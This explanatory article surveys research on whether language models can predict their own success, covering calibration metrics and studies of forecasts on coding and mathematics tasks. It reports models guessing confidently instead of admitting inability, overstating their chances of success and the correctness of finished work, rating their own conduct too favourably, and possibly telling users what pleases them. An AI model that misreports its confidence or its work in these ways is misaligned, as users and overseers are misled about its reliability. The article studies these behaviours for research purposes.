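# Can language models recognise tasks they are unsuited to? Self-assessment, tool use and mathematical skill

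## What self-assessment means and how it is scored

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to produce text. Self-assessment here means the model's judgement of whether it can do a given task correctly. The judgement can be a plain yes or no, a stated probability, or a quantity that researchers measure inside the model. Self-assessment matters because a model's wrong answers usually read as fluently as its right ones. A model that could tell which tasks it would fail could instead use a calculator, look something up, ask for help or decline.

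Some researchers call this judgement a "feeling of knowing", a term from psychology. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, say the term refers only to a function of the model and does not imply subjective experience. "Know" has the same limited meaning below.

### Knowing, doing, and doing with a tool

Four questions are easy to confuse: whether a model holds a certain fact, whether it can perform a certain task, whether it can perform that task with a tool, and whether it can identify which of the first three are true.

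*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a model lacking a fact and another of a model failing at an operation. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-source model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts, so it lacked the fact. They also asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, again only if it knew, and in ten trials the model answered 2 or 3. The word was in the prompt, so the model had the information it needed but failed to count the letters. Part of the reason may be that it receives text in chunks such as D/EEP/SEE/K rather than letter by letter. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers, spelled out the word and found one D.

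Different tools would help with these two failures. A search engine might find a birthday, but Kalai and colleagues point out that search may not help with a miscalculation. A line of code would count the letters. DeepSeek-V3 failed to recognise its own limits both times, because it answered even though the prompt gave it the option not to.

The opposite error also occurs. In an example from *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026), a model correctly names lignite when asked which coal is brown and fibrous, but responds that it does not know when the same question opens with "Do you know the answer?" On another question, it responds that it does not know when asked directly, then invents a detailed wrong answer under the "do you know" wording. These hand-picked cases don't show how often such errors occur, but they do show that producing an answer and reporting that one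 can produce it are separate behaviours. Wording can change the report in either direction, and the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) likewise finds that results depend on how researchers elicit confidence.

### The same model in a chat product and through an API

Whether a model can do a task also depends on the software around it. An application programming interface (API) lets a developer's program send text to a model and receive its reply. An *API model* is one called this way, and the caller decides which tools and instructions it gets. A chat product wraps the same model in a *harness*, software that supplies tools, instructions and memory, and the company that runs the product decides what the harness provides.

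Documentation from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, shows the difference. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the Claude apps start every conversation with a system prompt, a block of standing instructions that includes current information about Anthropic's own models. Anthropic updates these instructions from time to time, but the updates do not apply to the API. Access to tools also depends on the setup. A *tool call* is a model's request for outside software, such as a calculator, code interpreter or search engine, to run something, and the model needs a harness to carry out the request. Anthropic's *Code execution tool* describes a sealed-off environment in which Claude can run Python programs, including complex calculations. If the developer adds this tool to the API request, Anthropic says, Claude evaluates whether running code would help with the question, but otherwise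 the same model has to answer without the tool.

The correct answer to "Can you multiply two twelve-digit numbers?" depends on which tools the model has. The same model may be able to do it in a chat product with a code interpreter but not through a bare API call. A model can also misjudge its situation, for instance by answering as if it had an interpreter when it has none. For a fair test, researchers therefore need to collect the forecast and the attempt under the same conditions and report whether the result is an *unaided score*, meaning performance without tools. Studies of tool choice also measure, for each task, the *need* for a tool (whether the model fails without it) and its *utility* (how much the score changes with it).

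### Before the attempt and after it

An *advance forecast* is the probability of success a model gives before attempting a task, and *after-the-fact confidence* is the probability it gives, after answering, that its answer is correct. Kale (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, collected both from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. For the forecast, Kale showed the model only the problem, asked how likely it was to solve it on a scale from 0 to 100%, and added "Do not solve it at all". The model then attempted the problem as usual. Afterwards, Kale showed it the problem and its answer and asked for the probability that the answer was correct.

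Only an advance forecast can prevent a failed attempt, since after-the-fact confidence can at best catch the error before somebody relies on it. After-the-fact confidence is also a judgement about a particular answer, and experimenters take care to keep it separate from the forecast. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a set of tests of models' cognitive abilities, uses a separate dialogue for the question "can you answer this correctly?", so that an answer the model has already given cannot influence its forecast.

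Reasoning models make this separation harder. They write intermediate steps, often hidden from the user, before their visible reply. When asked for a forecast on a short problem, a model can solve the problem in those steps and then report how sure it is of the solution. The number looks like a forecast but is confidence in an answer the model has already worked out. To avoid this on a set of 1,140 short Python tasks, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, set the reasoning models' reasoning allowance to zero. They list this as a significant limitation of their experiment. People who use reasoning models generally leave the reasoning on. For a second set of tasks, software repairs that take many tool calls, they could let the models reason, because a model can't complete such a repair through hidden reasoning alone.

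Kale's instruction "do not solve" is weaker than a setting that turns off thinking, because the model can still work on the problem before giving its forecast. Not every model has such a setting. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) describe Claude Fable 5.2, launched on 9 November, as having "always-on adaptive thinking". A model like that may always solve part of a short problem while forecasting whether it can solve it.

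How much does a partial solution change the judgement? Fu and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, write solutions to problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. They then asked it "Can you solve this problem correctly?" after longer and longer portions of its own working, and computed

J = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)),

where P(Yes) and P(No) are the probabilities the model gives to those two replies. As the working grew, J moved towards 1 on problems where the final verdict was yes and towards 0 where it was no. The comparison here is with the model's own last verdict and not with whether it solved the problem. The experiment shows the judgement hardening as the working accumulates; it leaves open whether the judgement also becomes more accurate.

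### Scoring ten forecasts

Suppose a model forecasts its probability of success on each of ten tasks and then attempts them all. It forecasts 0.9 for five tasks and succeeds at three of them. It forecasts 0.7 for the other five and succeeds at one. Let pᵢ be the forecast for task i, and let yᵢ be the outcome, 1 for success and 0 for failure.

*Overconfidence* is the mean forecast minus the actual success rate, when the difference is positive. If the mean forecast is 0.8 and the success rate is 4/10, overconfidence is 0.4. Models usually err in this direction. Barkan and colleagues found overconfidence in every model they tested, as did *Blind Spots* (2026) on command-line tasks. The measure can hide large errors, because errors in opposite directions cancel. A model that forecasts 0.9 on five tasks and fails them all, and 0.1 on five others and solves them all, has an overconfidence of zero.

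*Calibration* is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For a well-calibrated model, about nine in ten of the tasks with a forecast of 0.9 succeed. Here it was six in ten, and two in ten at 0.7. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) condenses this into one number. One sorts the forecasts into bins, takes the gap between mean forecast and success rate in each bin, ignores its sign, and averages the gaps with weights for the size of the bins:

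ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |success rate in bin b − mean forecast in bin b|

With one bin for each stated value, ECE is ½ × 0.3 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.4. This equals the overconfidence because stated confidence exceeds accuracy in both bins. For the perverse model in the previous paragraph, ECE would be 0.9.

*Discrimination* is the ability to give higher probabilities to tasks that succeed than to tasks that fail. Psychologists call it metacognitive sensitivity, as *Agentic Large Language Models* notes. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a random success received a higher forecast than a random failure, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The ten tasks include four successes and six failures, which make 24 pairs. The success has the higher forecast in 12 pairs (three successes at 0.9 against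 four failures at 0.7). The forecasts are equal in 10 pairs, which adds 5, and the failure has the higher forecast in the other 2. AUROC is 17/24, or about 0.71.

Real models also tend to produce many ties, even though they aren't limited to two forecast values like the toy example. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, collected after-the-fact confidence from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B on mathematics problems. All three models gave most of their answers one of a few high confidence values, and fewer than 5% of responses had a confidence below 0.5. Because AUROC counts each tie as a coin toss, this clustering pulls it towards 0.5.

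The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome, and lower is better:

Brier = (1/N) × Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

At a forecast of 0.9, the penalty is 0.01 for a success and 0.81 for a failure. At 0.7, the penalties are 0.09 and 0.49. The ten penalties add up to 3.7, so the score, which is their average, is 0.37. A forecaster who says 0.5 for every task without looking at any of them always scores 0.25, which is better than this model's score.

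The table sets the model's forecasts beside three alternatives for the same ten outcomes.

| Forecasts | Overconfidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.7, as stated | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 for every task | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 for every task | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| 0.6 in place of 0.9, 0.2 in place of 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.20 |

Wang and colleagues warn that a constant forecast equal to the overall success rate has no calibration error but doesn't help in choosing between tasks, as the row with 0.4 throughout illustrates. In the last row, the stated forecasts are poorly calibrated but rank the tasks usefully. Someone who knows the model's record can replace 0.9 with 0.6 and 0.7 with 0.2 and get the best Brier score in the table. With the uncorrected forecasts, a rule such as "attempt anything above one half" would lead the model to attempt all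 ten tasks and fail six, while a rule such as "use a tool on the lower-ranked half" would work tolerably well.

In Kale's experiment, GPT-5.4's advance forecasts on 500 mathematics questions had an AUROC of 0.72, an ECE of 0.38 and a Brier score of 0.37.

The Brier score also depends on how often the model succeeds. If a model solves only a tenth of the tasks, a constant forecast of 0.1 scores 0.09, which looks excellent even though the forecast doesn't distinguish the tasks the model solves from those it fails. Comparing Brier scores between a strong and a weak model, or between an easy and a hard test, therefore means little without their success rates.

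### Training a model to predict its own success

Much of the later work builds on *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), an Anthropic study of models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The study covers both kinds of judgement. P(True) is the probability a model gives that a particular answer is correct, which is after-the-fact confidence when the answer is its own. P(IK), for "I know", is an advance forecast, the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, estimated without seeing a proposed answer.

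To train P(IK), the team took trivia questions and drew 30 answers from the model for each. If 20 were right and 10 wrong, the training data contained the question 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". They then trained the model, with an extra output attached, to predict the label. On new trivia questions, the largest model reached an AUROC of 0.864 and a Brier score of 0.151, and its predicted probabilities closely matched how often its answers were right.

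The skill only partly transferred to other kinds of task. On arithmetic, which was not in this training, AUROC was even higher, at 0.928, but the Brier score was worse, at 0.194. This means only the ranking transferred, not the probabilities. On story completion, AUROC fell to 0.606. Adding arithmetic, story completion and programming to the training raised AUROC to 0.987 on arithmetic and from 0.624 to 0.752 on school-level word problems, which were still not in the training.

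P(IK) also changed when relevant text was added to the prompt. For an obscure question about which state founded a rodeo hall of fame in 2013, it was 18%. It rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame came before the question, even though training had used only questions without accompanying text. This is close to predicting success with a tool, at least when the tool has already returned the right text.

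Kadavath and colleagues considered whether their model had learned only how hard a question is in general, and nothing about itself. To check, they trained two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, on different source texts and looked at the trivia questions that only one of them answered correctly. A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions only A got right and 0.408 on those only B got right. B's average was 0.477 on the questions only B got right and 0.409 on those only A got right. Each model's forecasts therefore reflect something specific to that model, but the difference is only about six percentage points. A general sense of difficulty can evidently account for much of the discrimination, so a high AUROC alone is weak evidence of self-knowledge.

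These numbers come from an output the team trained to produce them. They also tried having the model state a percentage in words, but dropped this approach after seeing no major gains in early experiments. Their result is therefore little evidence of how well an ordinary model forecasts when a user asks it.

### Why training can discourage admissions of inability

A model trained to score well on tests may learn not to admit that it cannot do something. Kalai and colleagues observe that most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than an admission. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and one, WildBench, gave partial credit. Their argument is based on these incentives; they did not train the same model under two marking schemes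 and compare the results. Other evidence is consistent with the argument but does not establish the cause. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that training on human feedback worsened the calibration of GPT-4's answer probabilities, possibly because the scoring models used in such training favour confident replies.

As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model a confidence threshold t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the model has probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With t at 0.5, a wrong answer loses one point. On the ten tasks above, the model with forecasts of 0.9 and 0.7 would answer everything and score 4 − 6 = −2. With the corrected forecasts of 0.6 and 0.2, it would answer only the five tasks forecast at 0.6 and score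 3 − 2 = 1. Under the usual marking, the overconfident model would score higher, with four points to three.

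## What models say about their abilities in general

The simplest way to find out what a model can do would be to ask it before giving it any task. Variengien (2026) tried this in December 2026 with the latest models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and reported the results in *LLMs don't know who they are*, an informal post labelled "quick experimental results".

Variengien used OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' APIs, to ask models "Which AI model do you think you are?" with no system prompt. Each model could give several guesses with probability weights, which did not have to add up to one. The models correctly identified their family, such as Claude or ChatGPT, but not their version (Opus 5 or Opus 5.5, say) or their tier, which for Claude means Haiku, Sonnet or Opus. In a chat product, the system prompt supplies these facts, so a model that names itself correctly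 there may only be repeating the prompt.

The models also estimated their own score on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one number for comparing models over time. Recent models underestimated their scores. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Haiku 5.5 gave themselves similar scores, although they are meant for very different work. According to the blogger thezvi in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Anthropic recommends Haiku 5.5 for the simplest high-volume jobs, such as classifying and extracting text. Thezvi would use Fable 5.2 for difficult, complex or long tasks. At least one of the two estimates must be far off, and they don't help a user choose between the models.

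Variengien then gave the models free access to the web and to code so that they could test themselves, but their estimates barely changed. Most of the change came from models finding their cutoff, the point at which their training text ends, and assuming that they must have been released later.

When a model has read little about an index, its estimate of its own score may be a guess about the scale as much as about its ability. An estimate that is too low is therefore weaker evidence that the model underrates itself than underestimating its performance on a specific task would be. On specific tasks, models usually overestimate themselves.

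### Questions that models expect to fail

*The Self-Execution Benchmark* (Ezra, Weizman and Azaria, 2025) asked each model to write a multiple-choice question that it would probably get wrong, give the right answer, and explain why it expected to fail. Nearly all the models wrote factual questions that they could answer. A small Llama model from Meta wrote "What is the capital of France?" and said it might choose Berlin. Claude 3.7 Sonnet asked for the exact value of the gravitational constant, saying it would have to recall precise digits. Gemini 2.5 Pro asked which fruits are botanically berries, saying that everyday usage dominates its training data. These models answered their own questions correctly when tested, and so did OpenAI's o4-mini.

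The reasons were wrong about these models on these questions, though they sound sensible and resemble what people often write about language models in general. The task is harder than it looks, because a model had to supply the right answer and so could not ask about a fact it lacked. It needed a question that is easier to write than to answer. Ezra and colleagues suggest some, such as multiplying two primes and asking for the seventh digit of each factor, or shuffling a list and asking for the original order. No model thought of such a question, and none objected that the request might be impossible. Finding one takes some ingenuity as well as self-knowledge, so the failure does not prove that the models knew nothing about their limits. The researchers also give examples rather than a count.

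In their main benchmark, published in August 2025, the researchers gave fifteen models three tests. In each test, a model makes a prediction about its own output, and the researchers compare the prediction with what the model produces in a separate session. Guessing scores 50% on each test.

In the test most directly about ability, models sorted four questions, shown with their answers, from easiest to hardest for themselves. The test used 250 groups of four questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects. Each model also answered every question separately. The researchers counted the questions it got right as easier than those it got wrong, and broke ties by the number of tokens (chunks of text) it had used. Larger models put about 70% of the pairs in the right order and smaller ones about 60%. Four reasoning models averaged 68.3% and four comparable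 models without reasoning 68.7%, even though the reasoning models answered more questions correctly (88.2% against 80.1%).

With success rates that high, the test is a poor measure of whether models know when they will fail. If errors are independent, both answers are right or both are wrong in about four-fifths of the pairs for the reasoning models and two-thirds for the others. Token counts alone determine the order of those pairs, so a model can lose most of its points by misjudging how long its answers will be.

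The other two tests concern behaviour. In one, a model listed five words it associated with a given word. In a new session, without seeing the list, it judged which of a set of words had been on it. o4-mini did best, at 63%. In the other test, a model predicted whether it would answer each of about 1,000 requests, some of them about crime or danger. For nearly all models, most errors were predictions that they would not answer requests that they then answered. Gemini 2.5 Pro got only 32% right, though Ezra and colleagues counted badly formatted replies as errors, which can lower a score below chance.

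General ability did not predict the results well. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked highest of the fifteen models on ordinary benchmarks but averaged 50% across the three tests, while the much weaker Qwen 2.5 7B averaged 58%. o4-mini had the highest average, at 73%. Developers have since replaced the leading models in this group, so the scores describe the models of early 2025.

### Limits that models set for themselves

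A model could be wrong about its limits and still describe them consistently. In *Mirage of Mastery*, a paper for the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), Kale tested this consistency in GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and Mistral Large 24.11.

Each model first wrote tasks that it classed as completely feasible for itself, 34 in each of four fields: science, technology, engineering and medicine. Kale then asked the model, in a separate prompt, to confirm that it could do them, and made three altered versions of every task, 408 per model. The alterations replaced technical terms with equivalents from the same field, translated the instructions into German, Spanish or French, changed the numbers by about 15%, and reordered lists whose order did not matter. Experts removed versions that had become harder. Finally, the model had to answer each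 altered task or mark it as beyond its abilities.

Each model judged altered versions of tasks that it had chosen because it could do them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rejected 46% of the altered tasks, Mistral Large 58%, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 79% each.

Kale concludes that the models had memorised solutions to the original tasks and mistaken this for an ability to reason about them. If so, they were overconfident when they called the original tasks feasible, and their rejection of the altered tasks revealed it. But Kale does not report whether the models could solve the altered tasks. If they could, they underrated themselves by rejecting them. The prompts also differed, since the model declared the original task feasible while inventing and confirming it, but judged the altered version under a prompt that gave it the option to reject the task. Kale does not report running the original tasks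 through that last prompt, which would show how many rejections come from its wording.

The pattern across fields only partly fits the memorisation account. Kale expects the most rejections in science and medicine, where textbook problems and standard jargon are most common. Mistral Large rejected 96% of the science tasks but only 40% of those in medicine, its lowest figure. DeepSeek-V3 had the most rejections in technology. The results do show that a model that says it can do a kind of task may no longer say so when the task is given with new terms, in another language and with slightly different numbers.

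### Where self-descriptions come from

Variengien suggests that models give low estimates because their picture of themselves may come from their training text, which describes the leading models of earlier years. Developers now also use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. The latest models have made millions of attempts at very hard tasks this way, but they seem to have no memory of them as facts about themselves.

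The order in which developers train a model makes this plausible. A model learns most of its facts in pre-training, from text collected before anyone could write about the finished model. The blog post *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs* estimates when this text ends by giving models multiple-choice quizzes on dated news events. It puts the end at late December 2025 for Claude models from Opus 4.7 onwards and late February 2026 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family. If Fable 5.2 comes from the same pre-training run as Opus 4.7, its pre-training text stops more than ten months before its launch in November 2026 and contains no reports on the Claude models released in between. Anthropic may have added newer information in later stages of training, so this shows only that the text could be out of date.

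Variengien's explanation is that a model's description of itself is really about AI models in general, and that this description is old. There is good evidence for the first claim. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, measured how nine models behaved in nine evaluations, running three of the models both with and without reasoning. The evaluations covered capability, bias, giving in to a user's pushback, lying under pressure and other behaviour. Each had many conditions, such as different exam subjects, and the models predicted their own rate in each condition. The researchers then asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general" instead of "you".

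From a description of the situation alone, the models' predictions about "you" had an average correlation of 0.04 with the measured rates, and their predictions about AI in general averaged 0.16, where 1 is a perfect linear match and 0 is none. When the models saw the exact test questions, the averages rose to 0.24 and 0.28. A model's answers about itself fitted other models almost as well as they fitted that model, with a difference of 0.02. The largest models tested, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, were no better than the smaller ones at identifying what was particular to themselves.

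However, this experiment does not show whether the general picture is out of date. A model could describe AI assistants in general from current information and produce the same correlations.

Another possible explanation for the low estimates is that training teaches models to be modest about their abilities, whatever they have read. Some evidence suggests that training does shape how models present themselves, though not always towards modesty. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that all 25 models rejected a description of themselves as deferential. For nine of them, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers compared the self-descriptions with people's ratings. The two were unrelated or negatively related on every trait except verbosity. In Blandfort and Pawar's study, predictions of harmful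 behaviour were 0.15 lower when the question was about "you" than when it was about AI in general. This flattering view of their own conduct counts against a general habit of self-deprecation, though models could still be modest about their skill.

A simpler possibility is that the models don't know which model they are. *The Artificial Self*, an essay on how AI systems understand their own identity, notes that an AI can identify with a whole model family. A model that knows only that it is a Claude model might estimate the abilities of a typical one. Fable 5.2 and Haiku 5.5 would then give similar numbers even if their information were up to date.

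Some fairly cheap experiments would separate these explanations. Researchers could ask a model to estimate the index scores of the best current systems as well as its own. Old information should make all the estimates too low, while modesty should lower only the model's estimate for itself. Researchers could also tell each model its name, tier and launch date. The estimates for Fable 5.2 and Haiku 5.5 should then move apart if the cause was ignorance of identity, but both should stay low if it was modesty. With open models, researchers could compare the pre-trained version with the finished assistant, since modesty taught in the later stages should be missing from the earlier version. The most direct test would be to train copies of one model on texts that give different accounts of what AI can do, and check whether each copy's self-estimates match the account it was trained on.

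Variengien's web experiment comes closest to one of these tests. The estimates moved mainly when a model inferred that it must be newer than its training text, as one would expect if the text had set the estimate. But they moved very little, and the way models search may also explain that. A study reported in The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* found that more than half of the agents' search queries came from their own reasoning instead of from earlier results, and that they used relevant evidence less than a third of the time. The study included GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and other recent models. A model that searches this way may keep a low estimate of its abilities, whatever the source of that estimate.

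Lack of a record is also only part of the problem. When Blandfort and Pawar showed models their own measured results on other conditions, the correlation rose from 0.04 to 0.19. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 0.28 when given the same results in the role of an outside analyst.

### From a general description to a particular task

One of Blandfort and Pawar's nine evaluations measures capability directly, by how well a model does in different subjects. The table compares ways of predicting which subjects will be hard for a model, and also shows the average over all nine evaluations.

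| Basis of the prediction | Capability | All nine |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, from a description | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Its answer about AI in general, from a description | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Its answer about itself, shown the exact questions | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| Its answer about AI in general, shown the exact questions | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, shown the exact questions | 0.62 | 0.35 |
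| Other models' measured results | 0.83 | 0.53 |

Before a model has seen the questions, its description of its abilities is nearly useless for ranking subjects by how well it performs in them. It judges its abilities much better once it can see the questions, so anyone who wants to know how it will do on a particular task should show it that task. Even then, asking the model about itself is barely more informative than asking it about AI in general.

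On capability there was little else for a model to know. Blandfort and Pawar estimate the share of the reliable variation that is specific to a model as

1 − (r / c)²,

where r is the correlation between the model's results and the average of the other models' results, and c is the highest correlation that the noise in the measurements allows. For capability the share is only about 0.04, because models largely find the same subjects hard. This agrees with the small difference that Kadavath and colleagues found between their two models' forecasts. It also means that the capability result alone can't show that models lack self-knowledge. The evidence for that comes from evaluations where models differ more. In tests of whether an agent keeps to a set policy, the share reaches about 0.97, and there too the other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour at least about as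 well as its own answers did.

These correlations measure how well models rank the subjects, not whether their self-ratings are too high or too low overall. Variengien found that the latest models rate themselves too low. A general self-rating can indicate a model's overall level, but like a constant forecast, it cannot separate the tasks the model will solve from those on which it needs a tool. Other models' test results are a better rough guide to which subjects a new model will find difficult than the model's own account.

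## Forecasts of success on particular tasks

Models judge their abilities better once they can see the task, so a fairer test is to show a model one task, ask how likely it is to succeed, and compare its estimate with the result. Researchers have asked for this estimate before, during and after the attempt. They have often used programming tasks because automatic tests can check whether a program works.

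### Before the attempt

Barkan and colleagues (December 2025) first tested models on short tasks, using 1,140 Python problems from BigCodeBench. Each problem asks for one function, which must pass a series of tests. Each model was told not to solve the problem yet, but to estimate its chance of solving it in a single attempt, from 0 to 100%. It was also told that it might have to solve the problem later, and that failing then would be "a very costly mistake". The same model wrote the function in response to a separate prompt.

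The models came from Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude families, and the newest were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All overestimated their success rate despite the warning. Most were better than chance at predicting which problems they would solve (AUROC above 0.5).

The researchers also ordered each family by general capability, using the average score on four benchmarks. Among the Claude models, overconfidence fell with each step up in capability and AUROC tended to rise. The Llama and GPT models showed neither trend. Most Claude models still had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models. Overconfidence may have fallen simply because the more capable Claude models solved more problems. A model that gives every problem a 90% chance of success becomes less overconfident if it solves more of them, and BigCodeBench is one of the four benchmarks in the capability score.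 But solving more problems would have reduced overconfidence in the other families too, and it would not raise AUROC.

Barkan and colleagues turned reasoning off to get true advance forecasts, so it is hard to say how well GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 4.5 would forecast with it on. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) describes research in which long reasoning led to better answers but less accurate self-assessment. Turning reasoning off still seems justified, because Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, found that reasoning models tried to solve mathematics problems when asked only whether they could.

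Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, collected forecasts for longer tasks, which a model cannot finish while forecasting. They used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software repairs that change 107 lines across four files on average. One copy of a model worked as an agent, carrying out the repair through many tool calls. A second copy estimated whether the first would succeed. Before the repair, the second copy could read the project's files and history but could not edit or run anything.

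On average, GPT-5.2-Codex forecast success on 70% of the tasks and succeeded on 35%. Claude Opus 4.5 forecast 64% and achieved 27%. Gemini 3 Pro forecast 99% and achieved 22%. Nearly all of Gemini's forecasts were close to 100%, so they were of little use for distinguishing one task from another, and its AUROC was 0.53, compared with 0.62 for GPT and 0.64 for Claude.

A forecast of 99% may mean that the model cannot tell which tasks are hard, or that it has some indication of difficulty but training has taught it to sound sure. The forecast alone does not show which explanation is right. The Association for Psychological Science's *Teaching Metacognition in Humans Versus Artificial Intelligence* draws the same distinction for wrong answers, between failing to recognise an error and giving a doubtful answer to please the user.

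### During the work

Forecasts should improve as a model learns more about a task. Barkan and colleagues tested this on 499 of the 500 faults in SWE-bench Verified, which come from real software projects. Each model had up to 70 tool calls to find and fix a fault, which was nearly always enough. It estimated its chance of eventually succeeding after every call, and again after submitting the repair. They tested five OpenAI and five Claude setups, this time with reasoning on for two from each company.

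Most models' forecasts did not improve as the researchers expected. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, became much less overconfident. Four of the ten setups had a significantly higher AUROC after submission than after the first call: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1, and GPT-5.1 without reasoning. Reasoning models did no better than the others, and sometimes did worse.

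The Sonnet models' AUROC rose in the early steps and then fell below its starting value. According to Barkan and colleagues, these models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to complete and more slowly on tasks they went on to fail. Suppose a model's forecast starts at about 70% on every task. After ten calls, it is 90% on the tasks the model will complete and still 70% on the others, so the forecasts separate the two groups well. After forty calls, it is 90% on nearly every task and no longer separates them. The best time to get a forecast from such a model would be early in the work, although several Sonnet models did better again when they reviewed the repair they had submitted.

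SWE-bench Verified has since turned out to be flawed. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of its problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, had tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. Faulty tests make models look more overconfident than they are, because they count correct solutions as failures. They could also contribute to the late fall in AUROC, if a model becomes more confident in correct solutions that the tests reject. They are unlikely to explain the whole fall, because most of the OpenAI models improved on the same problems.

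By contrast, Kaddour and colleagues found that the estimating copy's forecasts fell as they showed it the agent's work at 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through. The table gives the average forecast at each stage, followed by the AUROC. The last two rows are for finished repairs.

| When the model gave its forecast | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attempt | 70%, 0.62 | 99%, 0.53 | 64%, 0.64 |
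| A quarter of the way through | 67%, 0.53 | 87%, 0.49 | 58%, 0.62 |
| Halfway | 63%, 0.51 | 80%, 0.64 | 37%, 0.52 |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47%, 0.53 | 67%, 0.64 | 17%, 0.52 |
| After, ordinary review | 73%, 0.58 | 77%, 0.51 | 61%, 0.55 |
| After, search for bugs | 61%, 0.55 | 62%, 0.57 | 47%, 0.64 |
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |

As the forecasts fell, their averages moved closer to the success rates, and Claude's average fell below its success rate. But the forecasts dropped about as much on repairs that worked as on repairs that failed. Claude's dropped by 46 percentage points on the successes and 38 on the failures. A company that stopped attempts when the forecast fell below a threshold would therefore also stop many repairs that would have worked. Gemini was a partial exception, because its AUROC rose to 0.64 by the halfway point.

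Confidence may have risen in one study and fallen in the other because the two collected forecasts differently. In Barkan and colleagues' experiment, the working model gave its confidence as a number between steps. In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, a separate copy read a record of the work and was prompted to consider whether the approach was sound and whether there were signs of confusion, which may encourage doubt. The models and tasks also differed, so the two studies can't show which difference mattered. In Kaddour and colleagues' data, Claude's average forecast was 17% when the model read an unfinished record and 61% when it reviewed a finished repair.

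### Reviewing finished work

The best-known result in Kaddour and colleagues' abstract, that some agents succeed 22% of the time but predict 77%, comes from this last stage. The 77% is Gemini 3 Pro's average estimate after reviewing finished repairs. Its advance forecasts were even further from its success rate.

For all three models, the ordinary review of a finished repair had a lower AUROC than the forecast made beforehand, even though one might expect finished work to be easier to judge. The differences are small and not statistically significant. With 100 tasks, the 95% interval for the AUROC of Claude's advance forecasts runs from 0.49 to 0.78.

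Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible repair reassures the reviewer and draws attention away from what makes the task hard. One task required a browser to support a new dark-mode setting. Before the attempt, the model forecast a 45% chance of success, with the caveat that the agent would need the exact name of a setting in Chromium, the software the browser is built on. The model raised its forecast to 82% after seeing a tidy patch, but the patch failed.

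The researchers then told the reviewer to look for bugs, edge cases and gaps before giving a probability, instead of just asking it whether the repair was correct. On a task in a library catalogue, the ordinary reviewer gave a one-line fix an 85% chance of being correct. The bug-seeking reviewer found that a later step would still leave out the missing field and gave the fix 25%, and this patch failed too. Across all tasks, the new instructions lowered ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. The review cost about twice as much, at $0.52 a task instead of $0.23.

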